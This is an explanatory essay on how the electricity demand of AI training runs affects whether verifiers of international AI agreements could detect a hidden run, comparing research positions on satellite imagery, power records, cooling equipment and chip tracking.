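# How the difficulty of hiding an AI training run grows with its power draw

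## How much power a training run draws, and what hiding it means

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. During a run, thousands of specialised chips pass data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust its internal numbers. They repeat this for weeks or months. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A frontier run is about as large as the largest of its time.

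Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would forbid AI training runs above a certain size or require a licence for them. Each party to such an agreement would want to know whether the others were complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two breaches that a verifier would have to detect: an unauthorised training run and an unauthorised data centre. Both involve chips that need a great deal of electricity, and the equipment that delivers it and removes the heat takes up land, needs permits and is visible in photographs. The amount of visible equipment depends on whether the run draws ten megawatts (MW), hundreds of megawatts or several gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW).

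### From operations to megawatts

Every chip has a peak speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In training it falls well short of that peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run actually achieves. The number of chips follows from the size of the run and the time allowed for it:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

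A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the peak speed of xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI cluster in March 2025, as 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus had 200,000 chips of this generation, so each could reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days.

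The power of those chips comes in two layers. IT power is what the servers, network equipment and storage draw. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Engineers express the relation between the two as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, define as the total electricity use of a facility divided by the electricity use of its IT equipment. The ratio is always above 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues large AI data centres, put it at around 1.3 for such sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). When it lacks better evidence about a particular site, its *Methodology* assumes 1.2 at peak for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The second formula is then:

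facility power = chips × IT power per chip × overhead

At 1.3 kW of IT power per H100, 32,000 chips need about 42 MW, and an overhead factor of 1.3 raises the facility's total to about 54 MW.

Every later conversion between FLOP and megawatts assumes 1.3 kW of IT power per H100, a 90-day run, 40 per cent utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic and facility power of 1.3 times IT power. These assumptions give 338 MW for Colossus, reasonably close to the estimate of about 300 MW by Pilz and colleagues. Some papers round differently. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count 1 kW per H100 in *How to Catch a GPU*, so 10,000 chips draw 10 MW, whereas the assumptions here give 13 MW of IT power and 17 MW at the facility. The strict limits in the draft agreements they compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, or about half a megawatt to about 540 MW under the assumptions here.

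| Facility power | IT power | H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7.7 MW | 5,900 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 300 MW | 230 MW | 178,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 GW | 2.3 GW | 1.8 million | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |

All of the inputs can vary, and duration matters as much as any of them. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100). At the convention's speed, that run would take about 145 days. Finishing it in 90 days would require 160,000 H100-equivalents and correspondingly more power.

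The number format also affects how much power a run needs. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If utilisation did not fall, the worked case would need only about 16,000 chips and 27 MW. Newer chips also do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's late-2026 figures, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power for 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 0.81 kW each. The convention therefore probably overstates the power of a run on current equipment, perhaps by a wide margin. A verifier who relied on it to rule out a large run at a small site would be too confident.

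### What one machine draws on the meter

Nvidia's H100s commonly come in servers of eight, called nodes. The manufacturer rates a node at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, which is close to the convention. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of one node at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. It drew a median of 7.9 kW and at most 8.4 kW while training a model, built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, to answer questions about images. Its chips were busy 93 per cent of the time on average during this run. Training an image classifier drew a median of 4.7 kW with batches of 512 images and 6.3 kW with batches of 4,096. The larger batches used a quarter of the energy, because training took about five hours instead of more than 26. An idle node drew 1.86 kW.

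The node stayed below its rated power even in a stress test that pushed the processors and memory to their limits. It peaked at 8.5 kW, only slightly more than with the language model, which suggests that the other workloads did not fall short of the rating just because they were too light.

Readings from a single node are weak evidence of how much power a cluster draws, because nodes in a cluster also exchange data over a network. Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven readings with published measurements from multi-node training at a commercial cloud provider. Even the heavy workloads averaged no more than 76 per cent of the rated power, or about 7.8 kW per node.

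The language-model run drew 0.99 kW per chip, which gives some support to the papers that round to 1 kW. However, a node's meter does not cover the network switches and storage elsewhere in the building, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent to server power for such equipment. This raises the measured figure to 1.13 kW and the rated figure to 1.45 kW, with the conventional 1.3 kW between them.

Which end of this range to use depends on the kind of evidence. Operators size cables and cooling for the rated load plus a margin. At Brookhaven, for example, each rack holds five nodes rated at 51 kW in total and has a 70 kW supply. An analyst who counts chillers on a satellite photograph is therefore estimating capacity, while a meter measures consumption. According to Epoch AI, consumption at large AI sites averages 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so the two figures can differ by a third even when nobody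 is hiding anything.

### The three scales beside familiar loads

Ten megawatts is roughly the demand of a large hospital campus, and an electricity company has many customers of about this size. The worked case draws far more, at 54 MW. Epoch AI estimates that a site of just under 50 MW uses enough power for a small city such as Albany, New York.

The usual industrial comparison for a draw of hundreds of megawatts is an aluminium smelter, which runs a large electric current day and night. Pilz and colleagues equate the 300 MW of Colossus with the needs of 250,000 households. A gigawatt is about what Seattle draws on average over the year, by Epoch AI's calculation. New York City peaks at about 11 GW.

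The largest AI site in Epoch AI's catalogue in late 2026, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, and the next four have between 473 and 946 MW. Nobody has yet completed a known AI site of several gigawatts. But according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site with 3 GW of IT power would follow in a little over a year.

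A training run can draw far less power than its site can supply. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database of models to estimate that the largest run as of August 2026 drew a little over 100 MW, about a tenth of what the biggest site can supply. That estimate may be out of date, since it depends on what outsiders can estimate about each model. But companies also use the same sites to serve customers and to experiment, and Epoch AI finds that experiments, dead ends and unreleased models take many times as much computing as the final runs do. A frontier run could thus sit inside a much larger site, and a verifier would learn very little about it from the size of the buildings.

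### Supply, heat and means of observation

Electricity reaches a large user through high-voltage lines that end at a substation, a yard of transformers and switches that lowers the voltage. Cables then carry the power to the buildings. Some AI sites also run their own natural gas turbines, as the Abilene site did at first, and diesel generators commonly stand by for outages. Epoch AI notes that even a site that starts on its own power almost always joins the grid eventually.

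Nearly all of this energy becomes heat as current meets resistance in the chips' circuits. The chips store almost none of it, and only a trace leaves the site as signals in cables. A facility that draws 54 MW therefore gives off close to 54 MW of heat while it runs, and the operator has to remove that heat or the equipment will fail. In a modern AI data centre, a liquid takes the heat from metal plates on the chips and passes it to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it into the air.

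States can observe some of this without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images in visible and infrared light, informants, customs data and financial intelligence among the methods a government can use alone. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recommends imagery as one of several independent checks because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own. Inspections, however, require the consent of the suspected state, and so do flights through its airspace.

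Meter records are harder to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten say that using them requires the utility's cooperation, while Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the things a state can do alone, because spies might obtain grid data. Both descriptions are fair, but they imply very different levels of assurance. An agreement that grants access to meter records gives the verifier continuous readings for every large customer, whereas espionage may yield only some of that data or none at all.

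### Three meanings of "hidden"

Writers on verification use the word "hidden" for very different situations. Most of the discussion concerns undeclared sites, which are computing facilities that their owners have not reported even though an agreement requires it. A verifier may miss such a site because nobody has seen it, or because people have seen it without recognising what it is. The word also covers a site that everyone recognises as a data centre, and may even have on a list, but where nobody can show that forbidden work is taking place.

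A site can go unnoticed even if nobody is hiding it. In November 2025 Epoch AI's public catalogue covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. A year later it held 96 sites, and Epoch AI put its coverage of deployed capacity at 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent. The analysts began with the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and they expect to have missed many below 100 MW that no newspaper or database mentions. A site's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that its owner is hiding it. The catalogue is also a poor guide to how well active concealment (deliberate effort to keep a site from being found or recognised) would work, because the owners of the sites it lists did not mind being found.

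An observer with a photograph of a building must still work out whether it is an AI data centre. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. But Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as chips grow denser. Other sites can also show some of the same signs as an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hospitals and hotels use the same air-cooled chillers as a small computing site, and that cryptocurrency mines have the same flat demand by day and night.

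Forbidden use is the hardest of the three to establish from outside. The chips that train a model can also run a finished one to answer users' questions (inference), and the building looks the same either way. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is renting the machines at a site it has otherwise mapped in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating chips and verifying what known chips are doing as separate goals. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras for the first, but for the second they need records of what the chips did and ways to check those records, such as re-running part of the declared work. Power meters may also help. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power readings for the whole facility were enough to tell training from inference.

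Detection probability, the chance that a verifier finds and recognises a site within a stated period, covers only the first two situations. Power draw should also matter most in these two, since a bigger load needs more cooling plant and a heavier grid connection. Once a site is known, its size is much less informative, because a 1 GW data centre that serves chatbot users has the same chillers and substation as one of that size that is training a prohibited model.

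## Three positions on whether size gives a training run away

Researchers on verification generally accept that a larger site needs more outdoor equipment, but they disagree over how much a verifier can rely on that. Some argue that size exposes a run, because a larger site shows stronger signs and fewer other buildings share them. Others think a capable state could still hide a large run, since it controls its own grid, secure sites and construction. Still others would rather not rely on size, because the power needed for a given capability keeps falling and a developer can spread a run over many sites. These views overlap, and some researchers have supported more than one.

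### The case that size exposes a run

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods and sort them by whose cooperation they need. A state can use five of them alone, including satellite remote sensing and financial intelligence. Another three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need the suspected state's consent. The last two depend on agreed rules for chip design, under which chips would either transmit their location or send a report when used for forbidden work.

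Remote sensing and energy monitoring depend most directly on the power draw. Commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across, enough to identify specialised cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising for finding concealed sites, because the chips' heat is hard to mask. To monitor energy, a state would estimate FLOP from grid data or readings from its own measuring devices.

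Size helps the other detection methods less directly. More chips mean more shipments for customs officers to notice and larger payments for banks to flag. More people also know about the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These are development teams, which don't necessarily grow with power draw. The number of builders, electricians and equipment suppliers does grow, but the published lists probably leave most of them out.

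Few other facilities use as much electricity as the largest data centres. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, Aaron Scher and several co-authors note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data centre. They think it unlikely that any large data centre now gets its power through buried lines. They also suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly been turned into a data centre. Inspectors could conceivably visit every smelter, but not every hospital and hotel that resembles a small computing site.

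The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists detectability among five reasons for basing verification on computing power. It compares computing power with data and algorithms, which are much harder to monitor than buildings full of chips. A verifier could accept this comparison and still doubt that satellites would find every such building.

Wasil and colleagues describe energy monitoring as plausible in theory but unproven in practice. They expect coarse readings to catch only large violations, and they acknowledge that a violator might pass off the consumption as another industry's. As a precedent, they cite economists who used energy consumption to question China's reported growth, but that work concerned a whole economy, and a single 54 MW site would be too small to notice in a national total. They propose combining methods, so that electricity use, which they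 consider difficult to hide at large scale, could still reveal a site hidden from cameras.

### The case that a state can hide a run anyway

Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a government with ample resources, which controls much of what a verifier would depend on. It can refuse inspections, close its airspace and order its utilities to withhold meter records. It can also place machines on military land, which is already closed to outsiders. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities for this reason. Baker and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and their customers all collude on government orders. A verifier could then not rely on any of them to report on the others.

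Scher and Thiergart estimate that a small cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and consider that too little to help a verifier find a secret site. They expect that a state could hide each such cluster, including any unusual features of its cooling. They also cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity, so the state might not have to build a new one.

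Scher and Thiergart also consider how a state could power many clusters at once. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. Scher and Thiergart infer from this that covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts for a training run would be hard for a state but "seems feasible". The reactors show that a navy can build and run compact power plants of the right size. But reactors in service are being used to power ships, and they are weak evidence that a state could install one beside a data centre on land without anyone noticing.

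The claim is also limited to a run that spreads its hundreds of megawatts over many clusters. Scher and Thiergart think a single site with 100,000 H100s, which needs about 130 MW of IT power, would probably be detectable, so they don't disagree with Wasil and colleagues about one very large building in the open.

A state would need more drastic measures to hide such a building. Wasil and colleagues themselves mention underground construction, cooling that releases heat into a large body of water, and data centres placed inside power plants, but each has drawbacks. Intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction, although Scher and Thiergart note that these may not distinguish a data centre from other excavations. Baker and colleagues add that hiding a site usually takes more accomplices than building one openly. An underwater data centre, for instance,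 might require a contract with one of the few companies that have built one, and any of its employees could reveal the project. A government can reduce that risk by vetting and watching a small group of people, but keeping the group small gets harder as a site needs more construction.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for sites. Besides the difficulty of finding covert sites, they argue that chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. A duty to report every data centre above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks. They also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so inspectors would spend most of their time on irrelevant buildings. A state must obtain 5,000 chips before it can hide them, and the supply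 chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter.

Chip tracking also has a gap, because some of the chips that companies have already sold are hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect further work to identify many of the rest but to leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would need about 1.7 GW of facility power. Nobody suggests that one owner holds them all, but the number is large enough that a verifier would still want to look for sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and looking for sites, with more weight on chips.

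### The case against relying on size

Dangerous work may soon need less than 100 MW, so even a verifier who could find every 100 MW site might miss it. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year, better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3, and better chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends held, the power needed for a run of the same length would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year. A capability that takes 300 MW today would need about 62 MW after one year and 13 MW after two. A violator who could not get newer chips would benefit only from better algorithms and would need about 33 MW after two years.

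Baker and colleagues conclude from these trends that no agreement is likely to indefinitely prevent violations that use a fixed amount of computing power. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

Baker and colleagues are also cautious because of decentralised training, which could let a developer train one model across many smaller clusters without needing a site that stands out. They therefore count thousands of chips under one owner as a large cluster even if the chips are in many places. They class satellite images, open-source research and inspections of suspect sites as supplementary, meaning that these methods are too limited in scope or that a violator could clearly get around them even if the verifier carried them out well.

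In their own scheme, the verifier must check that declared work is what its owner claims, that this work obeys the rules, that declared clusters do no other work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A rational violator would target the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it. Power draw matters mainly for the last check, so a verifier who became excellent at spotting substations would have improved only one of the four.

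Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could complete all four tasks if fully developed:

- security features built into AI chips, which would log what the chips do
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that measure chips from outside, for example their power use, combined with re-running part of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
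- national intelligence work

For undeclared clusters, the layers that use external devices would include checks on a chip's chain of custody, meaning its location and owner from factory to destruction. Inspectors would track random samples of chips, and these checks would still work if a run were split over many sites. Whistleblowers could also remain effective, since a widely scattered project would probably need many accomplices.

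Baker and colleagues account for chips rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses. A verifier who tried to account for every large electrical load would have to investigate many businesses unrelated to AI.

The scheme's weakness is that much of it does not exist yet. According to the paper, violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and the most precise sensors might have to be installed on millions of chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state, and there may be fewer engineers to report violations or be interviewed as AI takes over more of their work. For an agreement signed in the near future, satellite images and power data would probably matter more than the label "supplementary" implies.

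### Different violators, standards of proof and buildings

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because each author has a different kind of evader in mind. A company that breaks domestic law has to deal with permits, utilities and a government that can demand records, and Scher and Thiergart accept that watching data centres may be enough to catch it. A small state can silence its utilities but usually has to import its AI chips, which leaves customs data and export records for others to examine. The argument from naval reactors applies almost only to the few great powers that have secure sites, a nuclear navy and a large domestic industry.

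The required certainty also varies. Wasil and colleagues want a method that is very likely to reveal a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might accept 90 per cent confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten use a more demanding standard, which is whether a verifier can rule out a hidden site. They would not rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents under active concealment.

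How likely a verifier should think a hidden site is after a search finds nothing depends on how suspicious they were beforehand. Suppose a search finds a hidden site nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. A verifier who put the chance of a hidden site at 10 per cent and finds nothing should lower it to about 1 per cent. One who started at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 9 per cent, which may be too high for a government that is giving up its own AI programme in return.

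A training run is also easier to detect if it needs a new site, because satellites can observe months of construction. An existing data centre or factory already has a substation and appears in the utility's accounts. Both sides can therefore cite the 500 data centres above 10 MW, since inspectors with access could manage a list of that length, while a state that refused access would have 500 possible hiding places. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement could steer every new chip into a monitored facility, a verifier would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. Chip tracking would then cover future production and site searches would cover the existing stock, so the two methods are less opposed than the debate suggests.

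### Where the positions still part

Even for the same violator and the same standard of proof, researchers disagree on some points, including how small a computing site must be before a verifier can't tell it from ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider 6 MW too small for power to be a useful clue, and Koopmanschap and Barten place the limit near 10 MW for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues give no figure.

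At hundreds of megawatts, the dispute is over whether an owner who actively tries to hide a training run could succeed. Wasil and colleagues expect a large operation's energy needs to reveal it, while Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly supply that much power, at least to scattered clusters. Neither side cites a test of detection against an owner who was trying to hide.

Heavy industry complicates the idea that larger sites have fewer lookalikes. A smelter already has the transmission lines and steady load that would make a new gigawatt site conspicuous. According to the proposal to inspect smelters, pictures of the power supply might not reveal a smelter's conversion to a data centre, although the cooling equipment still could.

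Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, expect splitting a run to help the evader because each part is harder to recognise. But each part needs its own building, staff and power supply, and the verifier has to find only one part to learn that something is wrong.

How far a hidden run would lag behind the frontier depends on how much power a state can conceal. In 90 days, a 10 MW site could complete roughly a twenty-eighth of the FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If a state could conceal hundreds of megawatts, its run might not lag, since Poleg estimates that the largest known run drew little more than 100 MW. Better algorithms would let a small hidden run reach capabilities that once took a large one. But developers with more chips can use the same algorithms, so the most capable models may continue to come from the largest runs.

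## Around ten megawatts: telling a computing site from ordinary buildings

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten mainly ask how small a site has to be before a search for it fails. They divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: stopping forbidden work on monitored chips, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that the third task fails first as facilities shrink. The other two involve chips the verifier already knows about, so small facilities make them more expensive but not impossible.

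### Ratings at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten rate the main search methods for sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They assume 1 kW per chip, so these sites draw about 100 MW, 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW. They give each method one set of ratings for an owner who makes no effort to hide the site and another for an owner who actively conceals it.

| Method | Active concealment | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
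|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Utility power records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Utility power records | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

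If nobody is hiding the site, satellite images are enough to tell a 10 MW computing site from ordinary buildings, but not a 1 MW one. Aircraft and drones do slightly better because they can photograph details a few centimetres across and capture a building from the side, though they still show only its exterior. Power records are already less useful at 10 MW because many other customers have similar demand.

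If the owner actively tries to hide the site, none of these methods fully works at any size, and all of them fail at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100 MW site would be difficult to conceal. They rate power records as partly effective at that size, which may be generous, since they also call evading power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale" for an owner who generates electricity off the grid. But the generators would be another thing to look for in satellite images.

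Other methods are harder to rate. Whistleblowers, permits and sales records can reveal a site that looks ordinary, but a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer documents. Intercepted network traffic is a weak clue, because chips in training exchange most of their data inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are impractical for searching a whole country.

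In *Is a pause enforceable* (2026), a summary for the online forum LessWrong, Koopmanschap and Barten emphasise the figure for sites that are not concealed. They write that a pause on AI development seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, although concealment may raise this number. A reader replied by quoting the pair's admission that they could not rule out concealed sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The reply is fair, because a government that breaks a treaty would presumably try to hide it, and for a concealed site the ratings imply a figure at least ten times as high.

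### Why the cooling equipment changes

Most large cooling systems use chillers, which work like refrigerators to cool the water that circulates through a building. An air-cooled chiller removes the heat by blowing outside air over coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower and partly evaporates there. Evaporating about four litres of water a second can carry away 10 MW of heat.

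According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. This is probably because even a small tower needs pumps, pipes and water treatment, while the electricity it saves grows with the amount of heat it removes.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. It must remove about 5 kW of heat per square metre, roughly 50 times what engineers usually allow for an office. Its cooling towers would be tall and stand in rows on the ground, unlike the smaller rooftop units of some commercial buildings.

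Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2018 survey by the US Energy Information Administration, which found that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres should therefore attract attention.

However, the survey sorts buildings by floor space, whereas a satellite image shows the area they cover. A ten-storey hotel that covers 2,000 square metres has 20,000 square metres of floor space, which puts it among the larger buildings that often have towers. An analyst would need to estimate its height, for example from its shadow. The United States also has millions of commercial buildings, and even a 3 per cent share is 30,000 buildings in every million. A tower on a small building is therefore little more than a reason to look more closely.

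At 1,000 H100-equivalents, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. The chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or a concrete pad. One unit can remove roughly 1 MW of heat, so the site needs one or two. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same machines.

A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor equipment looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, so an outside observer has almost no evidence that it is a computing site.

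The statistics are better evidence for a clear difference between 1 MW and 100 kW than for one between 10 MW and 1 MW. Central chillers serve 3 per cent of American commercial buildings, so they are about as rare as cooling towers are on buildings below 18,500 square metres. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten call the towers anomalous and the chillers unremarkable. The number and size of the cooling units probably matter more than their type.

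A verifier who looked only for cooling towers would overlook even some sites much larger than 10 MW. In satellite photographs of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch AI identified rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An unusual amount of cooling for the size of the building is a better sign, but it becomes gradually less noticeable as sites get smaller, with no sudden change at 10 MW.

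Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because it is a very useful clue to power consumption. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site that appears to have 10 MW could well have 7 MW or 14 MW.

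The choice of cooling equipment also depends on heat, and only indirectly on computing capacity. Under the conventions used here, a 10 MW facility can run 5,900 H100s. With chips as efficient as those in Abilene, it would provide about 9,500 H100-equivalents. If computing per watt kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the capacity of a 10 MW site would reach about two and a half times its current level in two years. Its cooling equipment would look much the same, so a detection limit in H100-equivalents will go out of date faster than one in megawatts.

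### A satellite-image classifier and four small sites

The direct evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

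This fits the cooling explanation, but four sites are too few to show where detection fails. A program that could recognise half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might begin to fail at 4 MW or 9 MW. The 6 MW cluster that Scher and Thiergart expect a state to be able to hide falls inside this gap.

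The perfect score above 10 MW is stronger evidence the more sites the program had to recognise, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not give that number. If there were ten, the program could still miss up to a quarter of all such sites, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 sites the limit would be about 10 per cent, and with 100 sites about 3 per cent.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly flags as data centres. The two rates should be reported together, because a program can find more of the real sites by flagging more buildings. A test like this can only use sites whose locations are already known, and nothing suggests that the owners of these sites were trying to hide them.

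Such programs can work much better with sharper images. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, built a test set from 79 scenes taken by Landsat 8, an American government satellite. A standard Landsat pixel covers 30 by 30 metres, so a building of 2,000 square metres takes up about two pixels. Epoch AI prefers pixels of 30 centimetres or less when it studies cooling equipment. At that resolution, the same building takes up more than 20,000 pixels and individual fans are visible.

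### How many sites share the signs

Even a perfect detector of data centres would leave a verifier with many legitimate ones to check. In *Compute at Scale* (July 2023), Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 per cent confidence that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 had more than 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Pilz and Heim considered their count above 10 MW probably too low, because it missed company-run data centres and facilities in China. That count also predates more than three years of rapid construction.

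Pilz and Heim gave no figure for the number of sites above 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that there are between about 1,325 and 30,000. Strictly, the lower end should be 335, since there could be that few sites above 10 MW. Either way, the range is too wide for a verifier to work out how many inspectors to hire.

The market-research firm 451 Research has a more recent list, which runs to early 2026. It covers more than 13,000 data centres in 130 countries, which is within the range Pilz and Heim gave for sites above 0.1 MW. But it concentrates on commercial providers, so it may leave out many of the company-run sites that Pilz and Heim also missed.

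Declarations would remove most legitimate data centres from the search. Until sites are declared, any data centre that an agreement allows could be mistaken for one that it forbids. The reader who replied to *Is a pause enforceable* also pointed out that some proposals would stop AI research but let companies keep running existing models, so many busy sites would remain legal.

In power records, other kinds of site can look like data centres. Large hospitals, university campuses, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines can all draw 10 MW around the clock. At 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten add cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, hotels and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. A utility can easily spot a steady 10 MW load and knows which customer it bills, but the load alone does not show what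 the customer does with the electricity.

There are probably enough untracked chips to fill many sites of this size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. But many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres.

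### One hidden site among 100,000 buildings

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the false-alarm rate matters so much. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of a suitable size, and one of them is a hidden computing site. A program examines photographs of them all. It is certain to flag the hidden site, but it also flags 1 per cent of the ordinary buildings:

wrong suspects = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

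The verifier now has about 1,001 flagged buildings, one of which is the hidden site. Each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being that site, even though the program classifies 99 per cent of buildings correctly.

Inspectors then have to look inside these buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors physically check any site suspected of holding a large number of chips. A team that visited one building every working day would need about four years to check 1,000. Most of those visits would be to hospitals, hotels and warehouses, and the inspected government might well start to refuse inspections.

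A more accurate program would help, but a verifier would need a very large test to confirm its accuracy. Reducing the number of ordinary buildings wrongly flagged to ten would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the program on about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm.

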